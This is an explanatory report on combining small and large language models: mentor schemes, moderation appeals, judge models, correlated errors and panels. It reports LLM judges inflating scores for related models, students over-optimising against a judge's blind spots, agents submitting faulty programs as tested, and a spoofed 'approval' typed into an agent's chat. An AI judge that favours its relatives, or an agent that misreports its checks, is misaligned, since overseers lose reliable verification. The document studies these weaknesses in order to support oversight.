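A system can check the small model at random instead of relying on it to recognize its own limits. In *MENTORCOLLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the small model writes, and the software compares its next word with the large model's at about a quarter of positions. If the words differ, each model writes a continuation of 16 tokens. Either the small model or a tiny trained classifier then picks one without being told which model wrote it, and the small model continues from there.

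This improved results in 12 of 15 combinations of small model and subject. The average gain was 3.0 points and the largest was 8.0. The large models supplied 18.4% of the final text. But the main tests capped answers at 512 tokens, which left the large models too few tokens to reason properly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved only 1.8% of the mathematics problems under that cap, compared with 45.0% when it had 2,048 tokens.

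With the larger allowance, random checks raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 45.4% to about 51%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only about one point, from 44.2% to 45.4%, while a rival method that handed over whenever the small model was uncertain reached 56.2%. Uncertainty can therefore still be the better trigger when a model is good enough for its uncertainty to be useful.

Inserting the large model's text without first choosing between continuations badly hurt the strongest small model when the large model intervened often. Weaker models sometimes did better without this check, because it rejected help they needed. On a commonsense test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's score fell with every mentor, from 53.1% to between 38% and 50%.

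In *Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the large model helps before the small one starts. It writes brief notes on the goal, the plan, the relevant knowledge and the key steps, first in 100 tokens and then, if necessary, in up to 500 or 1,000. After each stage, a classifier predicts whether the notes are enough from how predictable the question and notes are to the small model. The small model then works out the full answer. This resembles delegation by a large planner, except that the small model gets the whole problem instead of a piece of it.

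| System | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) | Computing on MATH, relative to large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (7B) | 77.1% | 65.2% | 23% |
| Large model alone (32B) | 80.9% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Tandem | 83.5% | 85.4% | 59% |

The pair beat the large model at mathematics but not at programming. Part of the gain in mathematics seems to come from stopping the large model before it reasons for too long, since cutting its reasoning short without the small model also raised its score, to 82.2%. A simple cascade that gave the small model either full notes or none scored 82.6% with slightly less computing than Tandem, so deciding stage by stage adds less than a point.

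The notes help only if the small model can use them. On counting and probability problems, the longest notes from the 32-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 76.0% to 82.5%, about what the large model scored alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 59.9% to only 67.1%, and a 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed. The smallest model probably couldn't carry out much of the plan in the notes, and the 14-billion-parameter model probably could have written most of it without help.

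## Content moderation appeals: a large model as second reviewer

Anthropic's advisor tool runs only when the small model calls it. In content moderation, the person affected by a decision can also request a review, so an appeal can catch errors that the first model made with high confidence. For example, a user who knows that hackers took over her account will appeal even if the classifier was confident.

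### Before the decision or after it

In January 2025, Meta announced that large language models would give "a second opinion on some content" before it enforced its rules (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). If an older classifier flags a post and a language model clears it before Meta takes it down, the post stays up and the user who wrote it never hears about the review. But users can't explain their posts during this review, and a second opinion on flagged posts doesn't catch harmful posts that the classifier missed.

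By the time a user appeals, the post or account is already gone, so each day of waiting prolongs the harm if the removal was a mistake. But the user can supply facts that the first reviewer lacked. Some platforms also hear appeals from people whose reports led to no action, according to TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who work in moderation. Those appeals can catch posts that should have been removed.

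The first results after Meta's announcement, published in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), showed that the company had acted on less content, and that users had appealed and won back less of it. These apparent improvements can't show how much the language models helped, because Meta had also stopped using automated systems to look for every kind of violation and was concentrating on serious ones such as terrorism and fraud (EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025)). Fewer removals lead to fewer appeals even if second opinions achieve nothing.

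凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from June that language models had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people. Human review might fall by more than 90% for some types of content. People still usually handled users' appeals.

### What an appeal needs

In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers, for allegedly breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later she received an automated rejection that included the line "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays the case from the New York Times, along with that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York. Meta deleted Rodney's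 accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over the accounts.

An appeal needs a fresh look at the case. TSPA describes systems that copy the original review as closely as possible, with little or no new information. These systems are consistent, but they are likely to repeat a mistake that the original process caused. Even a much better model couldn't tell from rereading Rodney's posts who had posted them. The reviewer needed the login history or her account of what happened.

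The user and the reviewer also need the reasons for the first decision. Hanson could hardly contest a category like "fraud and deception" without knowing which post or payment had looked fraudulent.

The reviewer must then have the power to overturn the decision, and the reversal has to last. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then reinstated him a second time. Finally, the ruling should change how the first model treats similar cases, or the next user in the same position will have to appeal too.

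Meta's stated policy meets some of these needs. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and the company adopts an AI system only after the system has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. This is hard to reconcile with Constantin's description of users whose appeals are handled only by more automation. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. Users can't tell from a rejection notice whether a person reviewed their appeal.

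Some users get a review by other means. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta staff, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. In autumn 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, and each time the company blamed errors in its systems (Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Ordinary users can't count on someone noticing, as prominent users can, so they depend on the formal appeal. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that mistakes had become harder for them to fix (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

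### How many mistakes reach an appeal

About 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a much lower error rate for late 2025, when the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That rate is a share of everything people posted, which came to hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. For every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals.

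The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. TSPA notes that deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal. The table follows a million removals at 91% precision, using invented figures for the appeal rates and the reviewer's accuracy.

| | Correct removals | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 910,000 | 90,000 |
| User appeals | 18,200 (2%) | 18,000 (20%) |
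| Reviewer restores the content | 910 (5%) | 14,400 (80%) |

Users win 42% of these appeals, although only 9% of all removals were wrong, so an appeal is evidence that the removal was a mistake. But 72,000 of the 90,000 people whose content was wrongly removed never appeal, and even a perfect reviewer of appeals would not help them.

A Meta spokesman defended the company's new systems by saying that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. But the number of mistakes that remain also depends on appeals. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes and appeals correct 30, leaving 70. The new system would make 87. If appeals have become harder and correct only 10 of those, 77 remain, so users are worse off even though the first decision has improved. Appeals would have to correct at least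 17 of the 87 to keep the total at or below 70.

Automation can also make many mistakes at once. In late 2025 a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Outsiders have little access to the details, but the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews a small number of Meta's decisions, has had early, confidential access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for public comment on when such systems should pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how to audit the results.

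### What European law requires

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform, free of charge, about decisions such as removing a post, suspending an account or leaving up something they reported. If the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it. The platform must also give reasons for its answer and tell the user what other redress is available. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

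So a large model can gather the facts, compare the case with earlier ones and draft a ruling, but on a platform in the EU it can't be the only appeal authority. If no one supervised the rejection of Hanson's appeal, the rejection would appear to breach the article. The article doesn't cover the furniture shop's refund decisions, because the shop isn't a platform for other people's content.

The article does not define how much supervision is enough. One employee might read every draft with the case file open, while another approves hundreds an hour. Cost is a weaker excuse for light supervision of appeals than of ordinary moderation. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, reports that ordinary moderators usually spend 10 to 30 seconds on an item. At that speed, the 36,200 appeals in the table would take about 100 to 300 hours, while all the removals would take about 2,800 to 8,300.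 Appeals deserve more than 30 seconds each, but even at five minutes they would take about 3,000 hours.

A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent body certified under Article 21. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It hears disputes over suspended accounts and over content that a platform removed or left up. These bodies can review a platform's decision but cannot force the platform to change it.

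### Whether hard cases have right answers

Huang, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, thinks research on moderation by language models pays too much attention to accuracy. Most cases are easy, and in those users want a correct answer quickly. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree about the correct answer, so a platform can't justify its decision by saying it is accurate. The decision needs what Huang calls legitimacy, which comes from good reasons and a process in which the user can take part.

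A case can be hard because the facts are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" is friendly if William supports the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader might take it as an old wartime insult. A rule may be too vague, like Meta's former ban on "support or praise" for dangerous people, which defined neither term. Two rules may conflict, as with the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which was both child nudity and historic journalism. Or a rule may defeat its own purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the rule covered the comment but reversed the decision because the removal conflicted with Facebook's values and with human rights law.

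Huang's ratings of four kinds of moderator show where he expects language models to help.

| Moderator | Accuracy, easy cases | Speed, easy cases | Giving reasons, hard cases | Involving users, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional classifier | high | superior | low | low |
| Language model | high | high | medium | high |
| Ordinary human moderator | high | medium | medium | high |
| Human expert | superior | low | superior | medium |

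In the process he proposes, classifiers decide the easy categories and a language model picks out hard cases from the rest. People then decide the hard cases and the appeals, using the model for background and for drafting explanations. Experts make the final decision, so the large model assists the appeal authority but never acts as one.

Huang thought language models were too slow and expensive for routine moderation. The cost objection is out of date, since reading a 2,000-token case at Haiku 5.5's price costs a fiftieth of a cent. The argument about hard cases doesn't depend on price, and it is mostly right. When the experts in Burleigh's study split two to one over a student's explanation, there was hardly a correct answer for a better model to find.

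Speed still matters in hard cases, though. Hanson and her husband earned their living from their accounts, and a thoughtful ruling after three months might have come too late to save the business. A platform could let the large model provisionally restore content within minutes when an appeal looks strong, and have a person decide before any final rejection. Staff would still have to supervise the restorations under Article 20, and the platform would have to exclude content such as child abuse material from provisional restoration, because restoring it wrongly does serious harm.

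Good reasons are also less reassuring when a language model writes them. Huang cites evidence that models that misread a post can still explain the decision well once a person has told them the outcome. He sees this as a way to save labour. But if a model can defend either outcome convincingly, its defence is weak evidence that the decision was sound. Two users with identical posts could receive opposite rulings, each with excellent reasons. The reasons become useful when a user can respond to them, for example by pointing out that someone else was using the account that week, and a reviewer has to address the response.

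Users seem to prefer that language models play a more modest role than moderator. Bernard reports research by Matthew Katsaros and colleagues at Yale in which people trusted language models less than humans as moderators but valued them for explaining decisions and guiding users through the rules.

Sorting the hard cases from the easy ones is also difficult. Huang would mainly use the model's uncertainty, which misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. Bernard describes a study in which language models failed to distinguish a banned opinion from a post quoting it to argue against it in at least 15% to 20% of cases. Many of those posts may have looked like easy violations to the models. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the errors substantially. Huang's process guards against such errors by sending every appealed case to a person, so users can have a case treated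 as hard by appealing.

### A different model, a different verdict

When a platform uses a large model for appeals, its choice of model can decide the outcome. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems and compared how strongly each rated them as hate speech. Two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Google's Perspective API. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different ratings. The gaps were especially large for some of the 125 groups mentioned in the sentences, because the systems differed systematically in where they set the threshold for hate speech.

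These systems are all older, and artificial sentences lack the context that a real appeal would supply. Newer models might agree more often, but better comprehension alone wouldn't guarantee it, since two models can understand a sentence equally well and still disagree about how offensive it must be to count as hate speech.

Suppose a platform removes anything with a rating above 0.8. The first model rates a certain kind of joke at 0.85, and the appeal model rates it at 0.6. Every appeal over such a joke succeeds, so the platform now has a lenient policy for people who appeal and a strict one for everyone else. It may also remove the same joke again next week, which TSPA warns can discredit both stages. Using the same model for both stages would avoid this, but the user would get a less independent review. It would be better to write down how the rule applies to such jokes and test both models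 on them. The platform would need to repeat the test whenever it replaced either model.

### When three judges disagree

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a study outside moderation that also used a large model to settle disputes. AI agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In 249 runs, an agent tested its own program and submitted it, but the program was wrong. The researchers wanted to know how the agents' checking had failed.

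1. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each read the full record of a run, together with a correct program and a codebook that defined six kinds of failure, such as testing too few situations. Each judge listed every kind it found and gave its reasons.
2. If all three lists were identical, the result was final. This happened in 104 runs.
3. The other 145 runs went to GPT-6 Astra, which received the original record and the codebook as well as the judges' lists, reasons and doubts, without the judges' names. Its instructions told it not to count votes or defer to any judge. It could keep, remove or add labels, including ones that all three judges had missed, and its decision was final.

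The disagreement rate is high partly because a single differing label was enough to send a run to Astra. The published agreement statistics imply that all three judges agreed about the most common failure, inadequate testing, in about three quarters of runs. If all six kinds of failure were independent and equally likely to cause disagreement, agreement on 86% of runs for each would produce the overall agreement rate of 42%.

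Astra had most of what a good appeal needs: a fresh look, the earlier reasons and the power to overturn. But the researchers never sent it the 104 unanimous runs. Any mistake all three judges shared in those runs became final, and models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes. In moderation the user could still object, but nobody appeals on behalf of a mislabelled computer program. The researchers could have sent Astra a random 20 of the unanimous runs. If it had changed two of them, that would have suggested an error rate of about 10%, though Astra might share the judges' mistakes.

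The results don't show how often Astra was right. Hamdi and colleagues developed the codebook by reading more than 20 of the failed runs themselves, but they acknowledge that both the judges and the adjudicator may have misclassified some cases.

### Whether a model has to obey the ruling

Ordinary software can carry out a ruling on a platform by restoring the post. When one AI agent sends a ruling to another, the ruling is just text, and the receiving model has to decide how much authority to give it.

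The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude assigns authority by role. An AI agent can be Claude's operator or user, just as a person can. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, but what they send back counts as information, not instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. Tool outputs have no authority by default, though someone with authority can delegate it to them.

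Neither document puts a larger model above a smaller one because of its size. If Fable's ruling reaches the shop's Haiku as the result of a tool call, Haiku may treat it as useful evidence and still refuse the refund. To prevent that, the shop has to say in Haiku's instructions that such rulings are binding, or have its software issue the refund directly. The second option is safer, because a customer could type "the appeals model has approved my refund" into the chat. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, when an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, which it may need to check.

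### How a ruling changes later decisions

A ruling on appeal can become a new rule for the small model. In the sofa cover case, the shop might add to its policy that the 30 days start when the customer collects a parcel from a neighbour. The change takes effect immediately if the small model has the policy in its prompt, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner does.

The Oversight Board's rulings work in a similar way. After reviewing videos from India and Brazil that people had posted to condemn sexual harassment on buses, the Board told Meta to widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness and to give reviewers clearer guidance (Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). Meta has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% (about 260) of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes both kinds of commitment, though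 a promise to explore is much weaker than a promise to implement.

Disputes can also improve a rulebook before it goes into use. Hamdi and colleagues first ran two trial judges, then rewrote the definitions of the categories that caused disagreements between them.

Some rulings are hard to state as a rule, and a worked example may do better. Google uses examples when it vets social media posts for a panel in its search results. According to Bernard, an AI rater gets clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts for each topic, while people check its outputs and send back corrections. The shop could store the sofa cover ruling and show it to Haiku whenever a similar complaint arrives. This only works if the search finds the relevant ruling, however, and a complaint about a parcel left with a hotel receptionist might not bring up the case about the neighbour.

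The shop can also use rulings as training labels. Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, and Samidh Chakrabarti trained COPE, a small moderation model, on different policies and the decisions each one produces. Like Safety Reasoner, it learned to apply whatever policy it receives. Training on decisions alone is riskier. At Sony PlayStation, classifiers trained on past moderation treated friendly mentions of minority groups as likely abuse, because those groups had appeared in the old data mostly as targets of abuse. The company used a language model to write more balanced examples, which reduced the false alarms without letting more abuse through.

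Whichever method the shop chooses, a wrong ruling affects later customers too, much as a teacher model's mistake spreads to the models it trains. TSPA notes that platforms rarely reopen old decisions after a policy change unless the person affected appeals, so earlier customers usually don't benefit from a good ruling.

Appeals also supply a one-sided set of corrections. Suppose Haiku wrongly refuses 100 refunds and wrongly grants another 100. Forty of the refused customers appeal and win, but none of the customers who wrongly received refunds appeal. If the shop trains Haiku on those 40 rulings, every one of them pushes it towards granting refunds. To balance the training data, the shop would also have to check a random sample of the refunds Haiku granted and train on those corrections.

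## One model in all three roles: errors shared by supervisor and supervised

The furniture shop could give every supervising job to Fable. Fable would write the conversations that Haiku trains on, check Haiku's drafts and hear customers' appeals. The shop would have one contract, one set of instructions and one large model to learn about.

But a single misreading could then affect every stage. Suppose the shop takes back "unused" goods, and the manager means this to include a table the customer has assembled once. Fable treats assembly as use, so it writes training conversations in which the assistant refuses such returns, and Haiku learns to refuse them. Fable then approves Haiku's refusal and upholds it on appeal, because it reads "unused" the same way each time.

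### What a shared blind spot costs

If Haiku gets 10% of its replies wrong, a checker that misses 20% of those errors leaves 2% of all replies wrong. A checker that tends to miss the same errors Haiku makes, and so misses 60% of them, leaves 6% wrong. Over a million replies, the second checker leaves 60,000 errors instead of 20,000, for the same spending on checks.

There are reasons to fear that the higher figure applies when the checker is also the teacher. A student trained to copy Fable's text also copies its mistakes. If the student is trained against Fable's scores instead, it is not penalised for errors Fable misses, so training removes only the errors Fable detects, which is how over-optimisation begins.

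An appeal to the same checker may change neither figure, because that checker has already approved every remaining error. Asking the same model again is also a poor substitute for asking a different reviewer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected repeated ratings of 250 items from seven open models and found that a model's ratings of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting. The customer can improve the odds of success by supplying new facts, but an appeal still helps only people who object.

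Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the overlap. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two models' error rates on the same yes-or-no questions, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share of questions that both get wrong is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If Haiku would decide 10% of refunds wrongly and Fable 5%, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of refunds. At worst, Haiku would make every mistake Fable makes, and both would be wrong on 5%. If the correlation between their errors were $\rho = 0.36$, an average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models of the same family, both would be wrong on about 2.9%.

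### How alike models' mistakes are

Models from different companies share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that both models in a pair got wrong. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher on Hugging Face, and 2 on HELM, when both models had the same developer. More accurate models agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

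Faulty answer keys may explain some of the shared errors, since two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong if the key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) built a detector for bad test questions, and 81% of the questions it flagged were mislabelled or subjective. But bad keys are unlikely to explain most of the shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of its estimation questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. It also found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

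Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by being right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much independent models of the same accuracy would, their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

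Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a later measure that sets a separate chance level for each question. This measure ranks pairs of models almost identically but gives lower values. The pattern looks sound, though agreement beyond chance may be smaller than Goel and colleagues reported.

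Newer models also share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%, so measuring models two at a time understates how often they all fail together.

Some pairs of models do seem to make nearly independent errors, but perhaps only on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while errors in a group of other leading models correlated at 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasting and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model. The shop would have to measure the overlap on its own refund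 cases.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Judges tend to be too generous to models that share their errors. Goel and colleagues had nine open models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although in a multiple-choice version the small Qwen was right only 41% of the time and the Llama 51%. Overall, judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The correlation averaged 0.84 and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They could not establish the cause, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability.

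Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used the best model from each company as the answer key. A model used this way marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one, so these judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. A large model that checks a small one from its own family is in the same position.

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested models as judges of students they had also taught. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of a small base model on each set. The teachers then judged the students against each other. The bias score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both teachers. If a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when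 the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student and 27.9% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, it was close to zero for both, so the bias is not inevitable. The table shows the Mistral student's result for each relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text.

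| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training text | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The smallest students showed the most bias, perhaps because they mainly learn recurring features of the training text, such as formatting. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut one bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was only 5.2% when the large model supplied comparisons between answers instead of text to copy. The bias was weakest in mathematics and stronger in writing, so Fable would probably judge Haiku's refund dates more fairly than its tact. Hidden traits could also be a problem. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how they pass to a student through scores from a judge with the same base model.

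Later work has corrected estimates of family bias. The usual method compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, which makes a judge from a strong family look biased even when it is fair. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. A Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and judges from three other families gave them 54.4%, a bias of 7.6 points, whereas the usual method gives 16. Across 9,312 judgments, all four families showed a bias, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of it was associated with familiarity, since judges favoured text they found easier to predict.

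*GAUGE* (2026) found the bias in recent commercial models. With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges, the bias raised scores for models in the judge's own family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but the two judges' rankings still correlated at 0.92. A developer choosing the better of two students could accept this bias, but it is a bigger problem when a verifier approves every reply above a fixed score, because inflated scores let more errors through.

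Other studies found little or no favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found no preference for any judge's own family. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of favouritism when leading models graded one another's answers on child safety. Some apparent bias may also be good judgment. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges did, but there were no physicians' ratings to show whether those answers were better.

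### The case for one supervisor

A larger model from the same family can still be a useful checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families on nine benchmarks. Larger models were more accurate checkers in all three settings, mainly because they rejected fewer correct answers.

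Models that were better at solving problems did not reliably accept fewer wrong answers as checkers. Within a family, they were more likely to approve a wrong answer from another model in that family. To measure the effect on users, Lu and colleagues subtract the small model's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are right. If Haiku is right 90% of the time and the checker accepts every correct answer, missing 20% of the errors gives a gain of $90/92 - 90\% \approx 7.8$ points, while missing 60% gives $90/96 - 90\% \approx 3.8$ points. The gains were largest when solver and checker came from different families.

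Gorbett and colleagues' results are more favorable to checkers from the same model family. They had 15 open models judge the same claims and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checker's own accuracy mattered more. By their formula, if Fable errs on 5% of cases and Haiku on 10%, with a correlation of 0.36, both err on 2.9% of cases, so Fable would correctly decide about 71% of the cases Haiku gets wrong. A checker from another family that errs on 10% of cases would share 3.3% with Haiku, even at the lower correlation. However, these models judged fixed claims, and the overlap may be greater when one model reads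 another's persuasive draft.

Using one supervisor also avoids contradictions between supervisors, though a single judge can still contradict itself. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel, and the moderation systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared rated identical sentences very differently. But more than half of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons also came out differently when they swapped the order of the answers. Even a consistent supervisor would repeat its mistakes, such as refusing every customer who had assembled a table.

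Some evidence supports the claim that one supervisor is easier to audit and correct. Kim and colleagues advise developers to calibrate each combination of judge and model against known answers, and a shop with one judge has fewer combinations to calibrate. Li and colleagues used human-labelled examples to adjust GPT-4's verdicts, and its excess of errors in favour of related models fell from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt did not help. If the manager discovers the mistake about "unused", one edit to Fable's instructions corrects both the checks and the appeals. Haiku will keep refusing, though, until the shop retrains it or puts the definition in its prompt.

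### Giving the roles to different models

Small student models often learn more from a teacher that reasons as they do, while a checker is more useful if it reasons differently from the model it checks. A company could therefore use a related model as the teacher and an unrelated one as the checker. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) separates the roles this way, with one judge for the training signal and another for evaluation. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge whose developer also made the model under test.

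A model from a different developer can still share the teacher's errors, because it may have learned from the same web pages or even from the teacher's answers. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested other models as reviewers of 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. A review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Opus in a fresh session that lacked the conversation behind the work. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review by each together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4,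 so the gain over two Opus reviews may only mean that GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Opus. Song also had no raw outputs for the Opus reviews, so the comparison needs repeating.

Replacing Fable with an outside checker at a similar price adds little to the bill, though the shop must test a second model and send customers' messages to a second company. Having both models check every reply would cost far more, about $39,000 per million replies, when Fable could write them all for $28,000. Using the outside model only for appeals is much cheaper. If 2% of a million chats lead to an appeal, the cost is about $560 at Fable's price for an ordinary reply, and somewhat more if the appeal files are longer.

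### How much a panel adds

A panel of models sounds like the stronger version of the same remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on questions that 100 people had also answered. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

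independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above about 2.6. Human annotators did much better, at 5.79.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

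*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. A majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, yet for 98.4% of questions at least one of the models was right. A panel may therefore be more useful for finding disputed cases than for settling them. The shop could send every split vote to the manager, although unanimous mistakes would still get through. Five of Kohli's judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine, so a shop that wants a panel can keep it small.

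### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

A program can catch some errors without a second opinion from a model. If Haiku writes "I have issued your refund", the program can check the payment log, and it can compare a promised date with the policy. Such checks cost almost nothing per reply and don't favour Haiku's style. The equivalent for code is to run it. Chen graded programming tasks this way, and every model failed on 7.9% of them. No vote among those models could have produced a correct program for these tasks, but running the code exposed the failures.

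A test detects only the errors that somebody thought to test for. In the engineering study by Hamdi and colleagues, agents submitted 249 wrong programs after testing their own work. A proof checker is stricter, because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and writing that statement can take a lot of work. Neither tests nor proof checkers can settle whether the shop should count a once-assembled table as "unused".

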